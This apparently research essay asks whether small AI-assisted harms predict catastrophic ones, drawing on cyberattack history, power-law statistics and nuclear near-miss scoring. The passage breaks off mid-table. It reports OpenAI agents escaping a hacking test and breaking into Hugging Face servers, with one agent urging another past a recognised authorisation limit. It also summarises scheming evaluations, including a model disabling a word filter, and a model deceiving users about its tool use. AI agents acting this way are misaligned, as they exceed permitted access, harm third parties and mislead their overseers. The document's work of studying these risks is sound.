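Because there have been no AI-assisted catastrophes, most of the cases that can test the link are attacks that people carried out without AI.

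### The case for a ladder

Small and large attacks often begin with the same steps. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had entered the power companies' networks months earlier through phishing emails, then stolen passwords and moved from machine to machine until they reached the controls. A thief looking for customer files would have done much the same until the last step. Some of this work is routine. In the leaked playbook of Conti, a ransomware gang, the tasks after a break-in include installing particular programs and running commands. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who mention the playbook, think AI could feasibly automate such tasks. If so, more AI-assisted thefts would be some evidence that the early stages of an attack on a power grid had become easier too.

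Groups may also progress from small attacks to large ones. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of a Russian military intelligence unit over the 2015 blackout, another in Kyiv in 2016, and NotPetya, the far more costly attack of 2017. The attacks seem to have escalated, but this is only one unit. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) studied terrorist groups worldwide from 1968 to 2008. As groups grew and gained experience, they attacked more often, but their attacks didn't become deadlier, and a very large attack was as likely to come from a small group as from a large one. If hackers are similar, a group's early thefts suggest that more attacks will follow, each with the same small chance of being enormous. Looking for groups whose attacks keep getting bigger would then not reveal which one will cause a catastrophe.

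Many small losses can also add up to a large one. In the FBI's 2025 figures, people reported losing $893 million to AI-related crime, not far below the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition requires the damage to come from a single incident, so thousands of separate frauds would never meet it. If a government counted a large enough total as a catastrophe, the second link would hold automatically and researchers could add up the losses, but the total would not be evidence about blackouts or epidemics.

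### The case against

Most criminals who use AI want money, and they wouldn't make any from mass death. But they can do enormous damage without intending to. In 2024, a ransomware gang attacked Change Healthcare, which handles payments between American medical providers and insurers. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) lists the attack among four computer incidents from 2020 to 2024 that each cost about $1 billion or more. The desire for money therefore doesn't guarantee that losses will stay below the legal threshold. It is a better reason to doubt that fraud or extortion will lead to an attack designed to kill thousands of people.

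States have the staff and skill for sabotage but may save it for a war. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. The damage they had already done would have given little warning of this threat. The espionage campaign that used Claude in September 2025 also breached critical infrastructure targets, and access gained for spying can often be used for sabotage. If political leaders decide when to use that access, large attacks could begin without any rise in small ones.

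Large attacks also face physical and organizational bottlenecks. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine lasted only a few hours because staff went to the substations and restored the power by hand. To cut off a region's power for weeks, attackers would probably have to damage hard-to-replace equipment in many places at once. James Zhang describes threat actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. A chatbot can plausibly make up for some missing skill and knowledge, but it is less clear how it would help a group raise money or stay together in secret for two years. If petty theft takes only a little skill while a catastrophe takes all six attributes, AI could multiply thefts without making a catastrophe much more likely. This protection may weaken as AI agents replace staff, as they did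 on a server where Google found software that discovered and exploited flaws on its own.

Finally, defenders repair the weaknesses that earlier attacks reveal. In May 2017, a self-spreading program called WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, and the outbreak gave everyone a reason to install it. Six weeks later, enough machines still lacked the fix for NotPetya to spread through the same flaw. NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others that had the fix. Repairs surely limited the damage, but the two attacks still shared a cause.

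### How one attack cost $10 billion

On June 27, 2017, Russian military hackers distributed the NotPetya malware through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. Once inside a network, it copied itself from computer to computer without further instructions. Many of the networks it entered belonged to international companies with offices in Ukraine, so within hours it had disabled computers around the world. The shipping company Maersk estimated its own losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total at about $10 billion.

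NotPetya did about $10 billion in damage, as much as 100,000 intrusions that each cost the victim $100,000. It was about six times as costly as the most expensive of the four incidents from 2020 to 2024, a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike that cost $1.7 billion.

The hackers behind NotPetya used methods that ordinary criminals also use, such as stealing passwords. The attack became so costly because the malware spread by itself and because so many companies depended on the same accounting program. Data thieves usually have reason to avoid that kind of spread because it attracts attention. A count of thefts in 2016 would have shown that many networks were easy to enter, but not how far a self-spreading program could travel between them.

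The attack could have done more damage. Henderson and colleagues note that as news of it spread, companies it hadn't reached began switching off their computers by hand. They see such reactions as a reason the largest losses may be smaller than simple extrapolation implies.

### Extrapolating from small losses

Researchers often estimate the chance of a disaster larger than any on record from the sizes of smaller ones. Many kinds of loss roughly follow a power law, at least among the larger events:

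share of events above x = (x / x₀)^−a

Here x₀ is the size above which the pattern holds, and the exponent a determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If a = 1, losses at least ten times as large are ten times as rare. They are about five times as rare if a = 0.7 and about twenty times as rare if a = 1.3.

Suppose investigators record 10,000 AI-assisted incidents that each cost more than $100,000. The table shows how many would be expected to cost more than $10 billion, roughly the cost of NotPetya.

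| Exponent a | Share above $10 billion | Expected number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 3,200 | about 3 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 | 1 in 3.2 million | about 0.003 |

Raising the exponent from 0.7 to 1.3 makes the catastrophe a thousand times rarer, but 10,000 incidents are enough to estimate the exponent precisely. If the true exponent is 1, the standard error is about a/√n, or 0.01, so researchers would usually get an estimate between 0.98 and 1.02. They would then forecast between 0.08 and 0.13 catastrophes, even if they had never seen one.

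This precision is real only if one process produces losses of all sizes. Suppose instead that losses follow two power laws: criminals cause 9,990 of the incidents, with an exponent of 1.3, and state hackers cause the other 10, with an exponent of 0.5. A researcher who fits one power law to all 10,000 will get an exponent of about 1.3 and expect 0.003 losses above $10 billion. The correct expected number is 0.035, about eleven times as high, and the ten state attacks account for nine-tenths of it. Collecting another 10,000 criminal incidents would make the estimate look more precise, but it would still be wrong.

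### Was September 11 an outlier?

Researchers have tested this kind of extrapolation on terrorism, which has a long record of small attacks and one far larger than the rest. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The largest, on September 11, 2001, killed 2,749 people in New York, and the next largest killed about 500. Clauset and Woodard removed the September 11 attack and used the others to estimate how likely an attack of that size was.

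Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the number of deaths followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.4. There were 994 such attacks, so a simple version of the calculation is:

994 × (2,749 / 10)^−1.4 ≈ 0.38 expected attacks

That corresponds to a 32% chance of at least one. For their main estimates, Clauset and Woodard refitted the curve to thousands of random resamples of the data, and tried two other curves on which large attacks become rare faster. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%. They concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier, and that large attacks may not come from fundamentally different processes than small ones.

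The journal published several critical discussions of the article. In one, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, and varied the minimum number of deaths required to include an attack.

| Source | Curve | Attacks included | Chance of an attack like September 11 |
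|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and Woodard | Power law | At least 10 deaths | 30% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Power law | Minimum chosen by the method | 35% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Stretched exponential | At least 10 deaths | 19% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Lognormal | At least 10 deaths | 11% |
| Reich and Porter | Generalized Pareto | More than 10 deaths | 9% |
| Reich and Porter | Generalized Pareto | More than 50 deaths | 1% |
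| Reich and Porter | Generalized Pareto | More than 100 deaths | Almost 0% |

Reich and Porter point out that in the southern United States, thunderstorms bring most of the rain but tropical storms bring most of the extreme rain, so data on thunderstorms are a doubtful guide to the extremes. They likewise ask whether the 853 attacks that killed more than ten people are comparable to September 11.

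Raising the minimum removes attacks that may be irrelevant, but it leaves very little data, since only 33 attacks killed more than 100 people. The estimate of almost zero is also uncomfortable because September 11 did happen. Either the flexible curve is wrong, or September 11 came from a process that even the other large attacks don't reveal. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2013) argues that the power law deserves some priority because it is the only one of these curves with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it, and because flexible curves can fit the noise in small samples. It acknowledges that statistics offers no clear way to choose between curves that give conflicting answers.

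Clauset and Woodard's own checks show how small attacks can mislead. For rich countries, they estimated a 3% chance of an attack like September 11 when their method selected which deadly attacks to fit and gave little weight to the largest. The estimate rose to 23% when they used only attacks with at least ten deaths. The less deadly attacks outnumbered the others and had a different pattern, so they lowered the estimate, much as the criminal incidents did in the invented example.

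The published margins of error may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in their *Discussion*, tested the method on simulated data with a known answer. Its 90% confidence intervals should have contained that answer nine times out of ten, but in two of six simulations they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the world stays roughly the same. White (2013), in another *Discussion* of the article, uses the assassination of US presidents to show how risky this assumption is. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none in the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected five during the rest of the century, but there was one. Schoenberg (2013), also in a *Discussion*, adds that people may act on forecasts about them and so prevent those forecasts from coming true.

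Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of an attack as large as September 11 between 2012 and 2021. If terrorists continued to carry out about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance would be 19% to 46%, depending on the curve used. With 400 attacks a year, it would be 4% to 12%. No single attack in those years is usually thought to have killed that many people, but this hardly settles the argument, because even the highest estimate for 2,000 attacks a year left a 54% chance of no such attack. The forecast does show that if all attacks come from one process, anything that makes small attacks more common, including AI, raises the risk of a huge one.

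### Data breaches and insurance claims

Thefts of personal data have one of the better records of event sizes in computer crime. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analyzed 956 incidents from 2000 to 2008 in which organizations lost control of people's data. The sizes of incidents above about 70,000 records followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7, and the pattern was similar for businesses, schools, government agencies and medical institutions. When the exponent is below 1, a few giant events make up much of the total, and the average tends to keep rising as more events occur. One breach, at the retailer TJX, may have exposed more than 90 million records.

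Maillart and Sornette infer from these patterns that once intruders are inside an organization, taking many records requires little more effort than taking a few. This is a good reason to expect a ladder in data theft. Copying a customer database takes much the same work whether it holds a thousand names or a million, so the size of the theft depends mostly on the victim.

Even so, the next forecast failed. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between 2007 and early 2015. It found that the exponent had fallen from 0.57 to 0.37, which means very large breaches made up a growing share. It also estimated that no breach could exceed about 200 million records, and that this ceiling would rise by half, to about 300 million, within five years. But *Data breaches in the catastrophe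 framework & beyond* (2019) reports that breaches of more than a billion records had already occurred. The predicted ceiling was too low by a factor of at least three, even though the forecast covered a single kind of harm and drew on hundreds of events.

The 2019 study also found that breaches of more than a million records had increased faster than those of more than 10,000, so tracking only the total number of breaches would have missed much of the change. A lognormal curve and a power law with a maximum size fitted the large breaches about equally well, but such curves can give very different estimates for events larger than any on record.

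Financial losses are harder to study because fewer victims disclose them. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examines losses from 2008 to 2020 and finds that the exponent varies by type of incident, with some estimates below 0.5. A single exponent for all computer crime would therefore hide differences that matter a great deal for the largest losses.

Henderson and colleagues nevertheless try to describe small and catastrophic losses with one power law. They used an AI model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each affected several organizations. Because insurance payments don't show the full economic loss, they ranked the events by number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The ranked events fit a power law with an exponent of 0.74. The largest was MOVEit, a mass theft of data through file-transfer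 software. They estimate that an event 100 times as large would happen about once every 206 years and cost roughly $200 billion. With the same exponent, a loss of $10 billion would happen about once every 14 years, so a loss the size of NotPetya's would be unusual but consistent with the power law.

The match is encouraging, but Henderson and colleagues mostly assume a single process rather than demonstrate it. Two curves that predict fewer huge events than the power law fitted the data slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. One of the four billion-dollar events was the CrowdStrike update, which involved no attacker. The 206-year estimate is also very rough, because estimates from resampled data had a standard deviation of 621 years.

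Older events pose a further problem for the fitted power law, which implies an event ten times as large as MOVEit about every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, as Henderson and colleagues' source estimates, there have been nine events of at least $10 billion since 1998. They reply that the number of victims is only a rough guide to the cost, and that 82% of the losses in that period came before 2005. The reply is reasonable, but it suggests that the process behind the largest losses has changed before. AI could change it again, in ways that claims from 2020 to 2024 would do little to predict.

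### When the largest events have their own cause

Didier Sornette, who co-wrote the data-breach studies from 2008, 2015 and 2019, also developed the best-known argument against extrapolating from small events to large ones. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009), he accepts that a power law often suggests that small and large events share a cause. On that view, a great earthquake is a small one that kept growing. But he argues that some of the largest events, which he calls dragon-kings, come from mechanisms that play little part in smaller ones.

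One of his examples is a piece of material under constant stress. Tiny cracks release bursts of sound whose energies follow a power law. When the material finally breaks, it releases many times more energy than the largest earlier burst. The cracks contribute to the break, but extending their power law would greatly underestimate the energy the break releases.

Another example is a stock market crash. The Nasdaq falls 10% in one day about once every four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in four million years. Markets have crashed by that much several times in recent decades, because one day's losses can lead investors to sell the next day. An estimate of crash risk based only on how often single-day falls happen would therefore be too low, even if that frequency were correct.

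NotPetya resembles the crash in that its losses weren't independent, because each infected computer could infect others. A record of separate break-ins, each with its own attacker and victim, contains little information about that kind of chain reaction. But NotPetya also fits Henderson and colleagues' power law reasonably well, so its unusual mechanism is not enough to make it a dragon-king. An event's size and the way it happened are different kinds of evidence, and they can support different conclusions.

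Sornette's argument also has a weakness, which is that it is easy to find something special about a disaster after it happens. He says there is no single method for identifying dragon-kings, but he believes their special mechanisms can make them predictable. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), which restates the argument, cites warnings his research group issued before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before large falls in Chinese stocks. Judging this success would also require counting the group's wrong warnings. If he is right, the useful signs of a coming cyber catastrophe would be conditions that let damage spread, such as many companies relying on the same software, rather than the number of small attacks.

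### Where a ladder is plausible

The evidence supports different answers for different kinds of harm.

| From small harm to large | How plausible is a ladder? | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft to a giant breach | Strong, though the size is hard to predict | Giant breaches start to require methods that smaller thefts don't use |
| Ransomware and mass exploitation to a loss of billions | Moderate | The next few very large losses come mainly from states or from faulty software |
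| Intrusions to a blackout lasting weeks | Weak | AI-assisted intruders reach grid controls or cause short outages |
| Fraud to a single catastrophe | Very weak | Fraud groups join in sabotage or sell attackers access to infrastructure |
| Small biological attacks to a mass-casualty attack | Unknown | Investigators find failed or minor attempts that used AI |

The strongest evidence that small and large ransomware attacks share causes is that criminals have already caused billion-dollar losses with methods they also use on smaller victims. A rise in AI-assisted extortion should therefore increase concern about losses of that size. It is much weaker evidence that an attack like NotPetya will happen again, because NotPetya came from a state that was willing to do damage without being paid.

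For blackouts, where intrusions occur matters more than how many there are. Even a few cases of people without a state's resources using AI to understand and operate grid equipment would greatly change the estimate, because they would show that a bottleneck had weakened. A short outage caused this way would be stronger evidence, because it would also show that someone was willing to cause one.

Fraud can do enormous harm in total, but fraudsters depend on their victims having working bank accounts, which gives them a reason not to want a catastrophe. The link between fraud and catastrophe would be stronger if the same groups also used their skill at deception for something like impersonating an engineer to get into a power company. Investigators would have to look for this in the histories of particular groups, because fraud statistics would not show it.

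In biology, there are almost no smaller harms from which to extrapolate. When Clauset and Woodard divided terrorist attacks by weapon, they estimated a 2.3% chance of a chemical or biological attack as deadly as September 11 over the 40 years they studied, with a 90% confidence interval from 0% to 8.5%. The estimate is low mainly because chemical and biological attacks of every size have been rare. If AI made them easier, that history would no longer apply, and there would be few small attacks from which to re-estimate how quickly attacks become less frequent as they become deadlier. A failed attempt could still be informative if investigators learned which steps the attacker completed with AI's help and what stopped the attack.

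## How could smaller harms be made better evidence?

Investigators could score each AI-assisted intrusion by how close it came to a catastrophe, as nuclear regulators have done with reactor incidents since 1979. This would make small harms a better guide to large ones than a simple count, which gives the theft of a customer list the same weight as a break-in that reached the controls of a power grid. Developers could also publish forecasts of harm before they release a model, so that nobody can pick out a test result afterwards that matches the harm.

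### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, where part of a reactor's core melted. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), one of the main questions at the time was how close other plants had come to the same outcome. For each event, analysts take whatever had already gone wrong as given and estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the core would have been damaged.

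Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant has two diesel generators, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of failing. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core, but it fails one time in 20. If the pump fails too, workers have a 4 in 5 chance of restoring power in time. The core overheats only if everything goes wrong:

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1 in 250,000

If one generator had already been taken apart for maintenance when the storm hit, its chance of failing is 1 instead of 1/50, and the score becomes 1 in 5,000. Neither event hurts anyone, but a disaster was 50 times more likely in the second.

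NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of score. For an event that forced the safeguards to act, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the probability of core damage given that event. For equipment that was broken or out of service without such an event, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the fault lasted. Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. For example, one generator might fail its monthly test and turn out to have been broken since the previous test, while the other was out for five days of maintenance in the same month. The plant would then have had no working generator for those five days without anyone knowing it at the time.

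An event is a precursor if it scores at least one in a million. The NRC calls it an important precursor at one in 10,000 and a significant precursor at one in 1,000, and reports significant precursors to Congress. For events that triggered a plant's safeguards, the minimum score for a precursor can be higher, because it depends on how well that plant copes with a severe loss of cooling. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored 6 in a million and didn't qualify, because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million.

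| Event | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | A fire disabled a large amount of equipment | 0.39 |
| Davis-Besse, 1985 | The main cooling water stopped, and an operator's mistake cut off the backup | 0.01 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Inspectors found damage to the reactor vessel's lid and possible faults in backup cooling | 0.006 |
| Catawba 2, 1996 | Outside power failed in a storm, and part of the backup supply stayed dead for over two hours | 0.002 |
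| South Texas 1, 2024 | Outside power failed, and the backups started | 0.000004 |

The score for Browns Ferry comes from *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. None of the five events damaged a core, but the first was about 100,000 times more likely to do so than the last.

### What a score adds to a count

Scores can be added up to estimate the risk across a whole industry. Suppose that over 1,000 reactor-years, such as 100 reactors running for ten years, analysts record three events with scores of 0.001, 0.00001 and 0.000001. The estimated risk is:

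(0.001 + 0.00001 + 0.000001) / 1,000 ≈ 0.000001

The estimated risk is about one in a million per reactor-year, and 99% of it comes from one of three events. Without the other two, there would be two-thirds fewer events, but the estimated risk would hardly change.

The real figures are almost as lopsided. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, which both began with a loss of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk.

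The number of precursors and the level of risk can also move in different directions. Sattison reports 169 precursors in the eleven years from 1969 to 1979 and 58 in the next two, so the number per year rose. But the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years to 0.16. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added protections and fewer failures that occurred together.

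These estimates depend on the risk model, and there have been too few accidents to check them well. American power reactors have had no core damage since Three Mile Island. With about 100 reactors running for 40 years, the rate estimated for the 1970s would imply about nine accidents, so that rate clearly didn't persist. The rate estimated for 1980–81 would imply 0.64 accidents and a 53% chance of none. A rate one-tenth as high would give a 94% chance of none. We therefore can't tell from this record which of these last two rates is closer to the truth.

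The program also relies on nearly complete reporting and a mature risk model, both of which AI lacks. US law requires nuclear plants to report failures of safety equipment, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, so Sattison considers compliance almost complete. The NRC also has a computer model of each plant, which analysts adjust to match the event they are studying. Sattison lists a mature risk model among the conditions for such a program because analysts need some confidence that they have identified the possible routes to an accident.

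Even the nuclear program leaves security-related reports out of its scoring, perhaps because the chance that a saboteur will try another way in is much harder to estimate than the chance that a pump will fail. Anyone who scores AI misuse will have to estimate what an attacker would try next.

### Scoring the Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented candidate for such a score is the intrusion of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. The intrusion had a real victim but was very far from a catastrophe.

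An analyst would first list the barriers between the test and a much worse outcome. The table draws mainly on the Axios article and on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Barrier | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the models | OpenAI had reduced them for the test |
| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | Failed, and failed again soon after a repair |
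| Early warnings | OpenAI staff saw signs in late May and on June 27 but let the tests go on |
| Hugging Face's defenses | Failed to keep the agents out |
| Hugging Face's response | Held, though only after the intrusion |
| Separation from OpenAI's customers | Held |
| OpenAI's later monitoring | An alert on July 19 led staff to begin stopping the tests |

Hugging Face's response did not depend on OpenAI. When OpenAI contacted the company to have the credentials revoked, it learned that they had already been revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

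The reduced safeguards resemble a generator that is out for maintenance, which the nuclear program counts as missing even if nobody made a mistake. The same rule makes sense here. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the same agents would have been less dangerous in a public product than in the laboratory. But detecting an intrusion doesn't always stop it. Staff had already seen warnings in June and decided that the test could continue.

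The agents' aim, which was to find answers to the test, may have mattered more than any of these barriers. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the intrusion found that the agent was exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously, and not trying to break things (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's records, one agent recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized and paused, but another agent then told it to go ahead. The agents' caution was therefore a weak barrier.

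### Why nobody can give the remaining probability

In a hypothetical case, two analysts agree that the intrusion could have caused $1 billion in damage only if the agents had also adopted a destructive aim, reached systems that many companies depend on, and kept going after defenders noticed them.

| | Destructive aim | Critical systems | Outlasting defenders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
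| Analyst B | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 200 |

Under the NRC's thresholds, A's score counts as an ordinary precursor and B's as a significant one, which should be reported to Congress. The scores differ by a factor of 500, and no existing data could settle the disagreement.

Nuclear analysts have records of how many times plants have tried to use a type of pump and how many times it has failed. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI agent escapes an isolated test environment or commits sabotage. Such figures would also go out of date quickly, because a new model may be much better than the last one at getting past the same barrier.

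Multiplying the probabilities also requires each one to be conditional on the earlier failures. An agent good enough to get through one network's defenses is more likely to get through another's, and unlike a broken pump, it can look for ways to cause the next failure. Failures can be linked in nuclear plants too, as the fire at Browns Ferry showed, but engineers can work out from a plant's layout which cables a fire would reach. They have no similar way to work out which defenses an agent would get through if it finds flaws nobody knew about.

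Nuclear analysts have also agreed on the outcome they are trying to prevent. An AI intrusion could lead to many kinds of catastrophe, so it would need a separate score for each. The same intrusion might have come close to causing a worldwide software outage but nowhere near causing a blackout.

Listing the barriers is useful even without a probability. For each AI-assisted intrusion, investigators could record which barriers were absent, failed, held or were never tested. Two teams could then score the same events separately and publish both results. If their scores differ by a factor of 500, readers will know not to rely on them. But the teams might still agree on the order, and rank one intrusion that reached grid controls far above a thousand thefts of customer data.

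Studying one event closely can also reveal causes that should be fixed whatever the event's score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the intrusion. Agents that had no acceptable way to give up kept trying riskier methods. An acceptable way to give up would probably make another such intrusion less likely, but it would do little to stop criminals, because this intrusion was an accident.

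### Can developers predict how a model will behave?

Scores for past events don't show whether test results predict future ones. Finding out requires making a forecast and then checking it, which OpenAI has tried with the misbehavior of its own models.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a newer model would misbehave in real conversations. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the newer model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. They used the share of bad replies as the forecast, and the same grader later measured the rate in real conversations with the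 newer model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

Across three models and 20 kinds of misbehavior, the forecasts and the observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the usual tests did so in 7.

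The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehavior are always common and others always rare, so a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change could also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the model with the strictest test, the simulation did no better overall than that assumption. But the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

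The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they think engineers can fix. They updated their method after GPT-5.4's release and then froze the forecasts before looking at the results, so the test was not quite a prediction made in advance.

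Models rarely recognize the method as a test, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. When GPT-5.2 judged whether conversations came from a test, it flagged at least 98.9% of those from the traditional tests, but only about 5% of the simulated conversations and a similar share of the real ones.

The method is much less suited to catastrophes. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations will miss it about nine times out of ten. The forecasts also left out OpenAI's API and its coding agent, where an attacker would be most likely to run automated intrusions.

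### A test that didn't predict another test

In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, checked whether its own early-warning tests for scheming had worked. A model schemes when it deceives or undermines its developers or users to pursue a goal.

In May 2024, Apollo built tests of reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know, two abilities it thought scheming required. In one test, the model has to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter keeps scrambling the word, and remove it from the filter's list. That December, Apollo published tests of scheming itself. It later ran both sets on 22 models, with 100 attempts at each test. Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones.

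The early tests had low to medium predictive power. The easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. Many models scored zero on the hard tests, which often depended on a single unexpected insight, such as suspecting that something was altering the model's own words. A developer could therefore have been wrong to take a zero as a sign that scheming was a long way off. Apollo looked for pairs of thresholds that would have given reliable warning, but the pairs that rarely missed a scheming model were often almost trivial. It considers the tests clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions and recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

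The early tests may have mostly measured general ability. Scores on them correlated at 0.82 with a general index of the models' abilities, compared with 0.41 for the scheming tests. Apollo suggests that scheming depends on a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. Tests of hacking ability probably have a similar weakness, because the number of intrusions also depends on what attackers want and what a model costs.

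OpenAI counted bad replies, most of which may have hurt nobody, and Apollo compared one set of tests with another, so neither measured harm to victims. Apollo's tests shared the same models, software and evaluators, which should have made prediction easier than it would be for crimes. Apollo's weak result is therefore a reason to doubt that a test score will predict intrusions unless someone has shown that it does.

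### Publishing the prediction first

A study of real harm would start with a numerical forecast that could turn out to be wrong. Before releasing a model, the developer might predict that investigators will link between 30 and 60 intrusions to it per million users in the first year, with no more than two costing over $10 million. An outside body would record the forecast and its date.

Developers often restrict the models that score highest on risk indicators, which can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. They could avoid this by making two forecasts of intrusions, one for open release and one for restricted access. Only the forecast that matches the actual release can be checked, but a low number of intrusions under restricted access would no longer count against the forecast for open release.

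Each forecast should also be compared with two simple baselines. One is that the new model will cause as much harm as the last one, and the other is that the recent trend will continue. Harms and test scores have both been rising, so a forecast based on scores should count as a success only if it is more accurate than both baselines. Williams and colleagues' result for GPT-5.4 shows that even the first can be hard to beat.

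Researchers would have to decide before the study what counts as an AI-assisted intrusion. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice about the thresholds at which developers treat an ability as dangerous. A threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and correspond to a specific threat, and experts should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. The paper recommends that any arguments about the threshold happen while the test is being designed, not when the result is known. In a study of harm, the investigators who classify intrusions also shouldn't know how the models scored.

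Changes in detection could still distort the count. To prevent this, security firms could examine a random sample of 500 intrusions every quarter, using the same procedure each time. If they found signs of AI in 25 one quarter and 50 in a later one, the increase would not be due to a more thorough search, though attackers might have become more careless about hiding their use of AI. The developer would have to supply data on exposure, such as the number of active accounts or the amount of use.

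### Separating the model's effect from everything else

Staggered releases would help to show whether a model caused the harm that followed. Suppose a developer releases a model to one group of countries in January and to another in July. Intrusions by attackers in the first group rise from 40 in October through December to 70 in January through March. In the second group, which doesn't have access yet, they rise from 40 to 50 over the same period. If conditions otherwise changed equally in both groups, 10 of the 30 additional intrusions in the first group would have happened anyway, and the release accounts for about 20.

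Some attackers in the second group would buy access through somebody else's account, which would raise the number of intrusions there and make the model's effect look smaller than it is. Investigators would also have to sort intrusions by the attackers' location rather than the victims', and they often can't determine where the attackers were.

A developer can make a cleaner comparison when it introduces a new safeguard. If extending the safeguard to all accounts takes three months, for example, the developer can choose the order at random and compare misuse in accounts that already have it with misuse in those that don't yet have it. This avoids removing existing protections from randomly chosen users, which a developer shouldn't do. The comparison would also test whether the safeguard reduces harm. Banned users who return with new accounts would make the comparison less reliable, so the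 developer would have to link accounts that appear to belong to the same person.

The study should include crimes that AI probably doesn't affect much, such as the theft of bank cards from wallets. Suppose reports of online fraud rise by 40% after a release, while reports of stolen cards to the same agency rise by 30%. Much of the increase in fraud reports then probably reflects a greater willingness to report crime. Relative to reports of stolen cards, fraud reports rose by only about 8% (1.40/1.30). This kind of comparison would have helped interpret the rise in several types of fraud in the FBI's 2025 figures.

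### Does the prediction hold for larger harms?

If a test predicts small intrusions, researchers should check whether it predicts larger ones equally well. The table shows two possible results. Each figure is the factor by which intrusions increase when a model's score rises by ten points.

| Loss per intrusion | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
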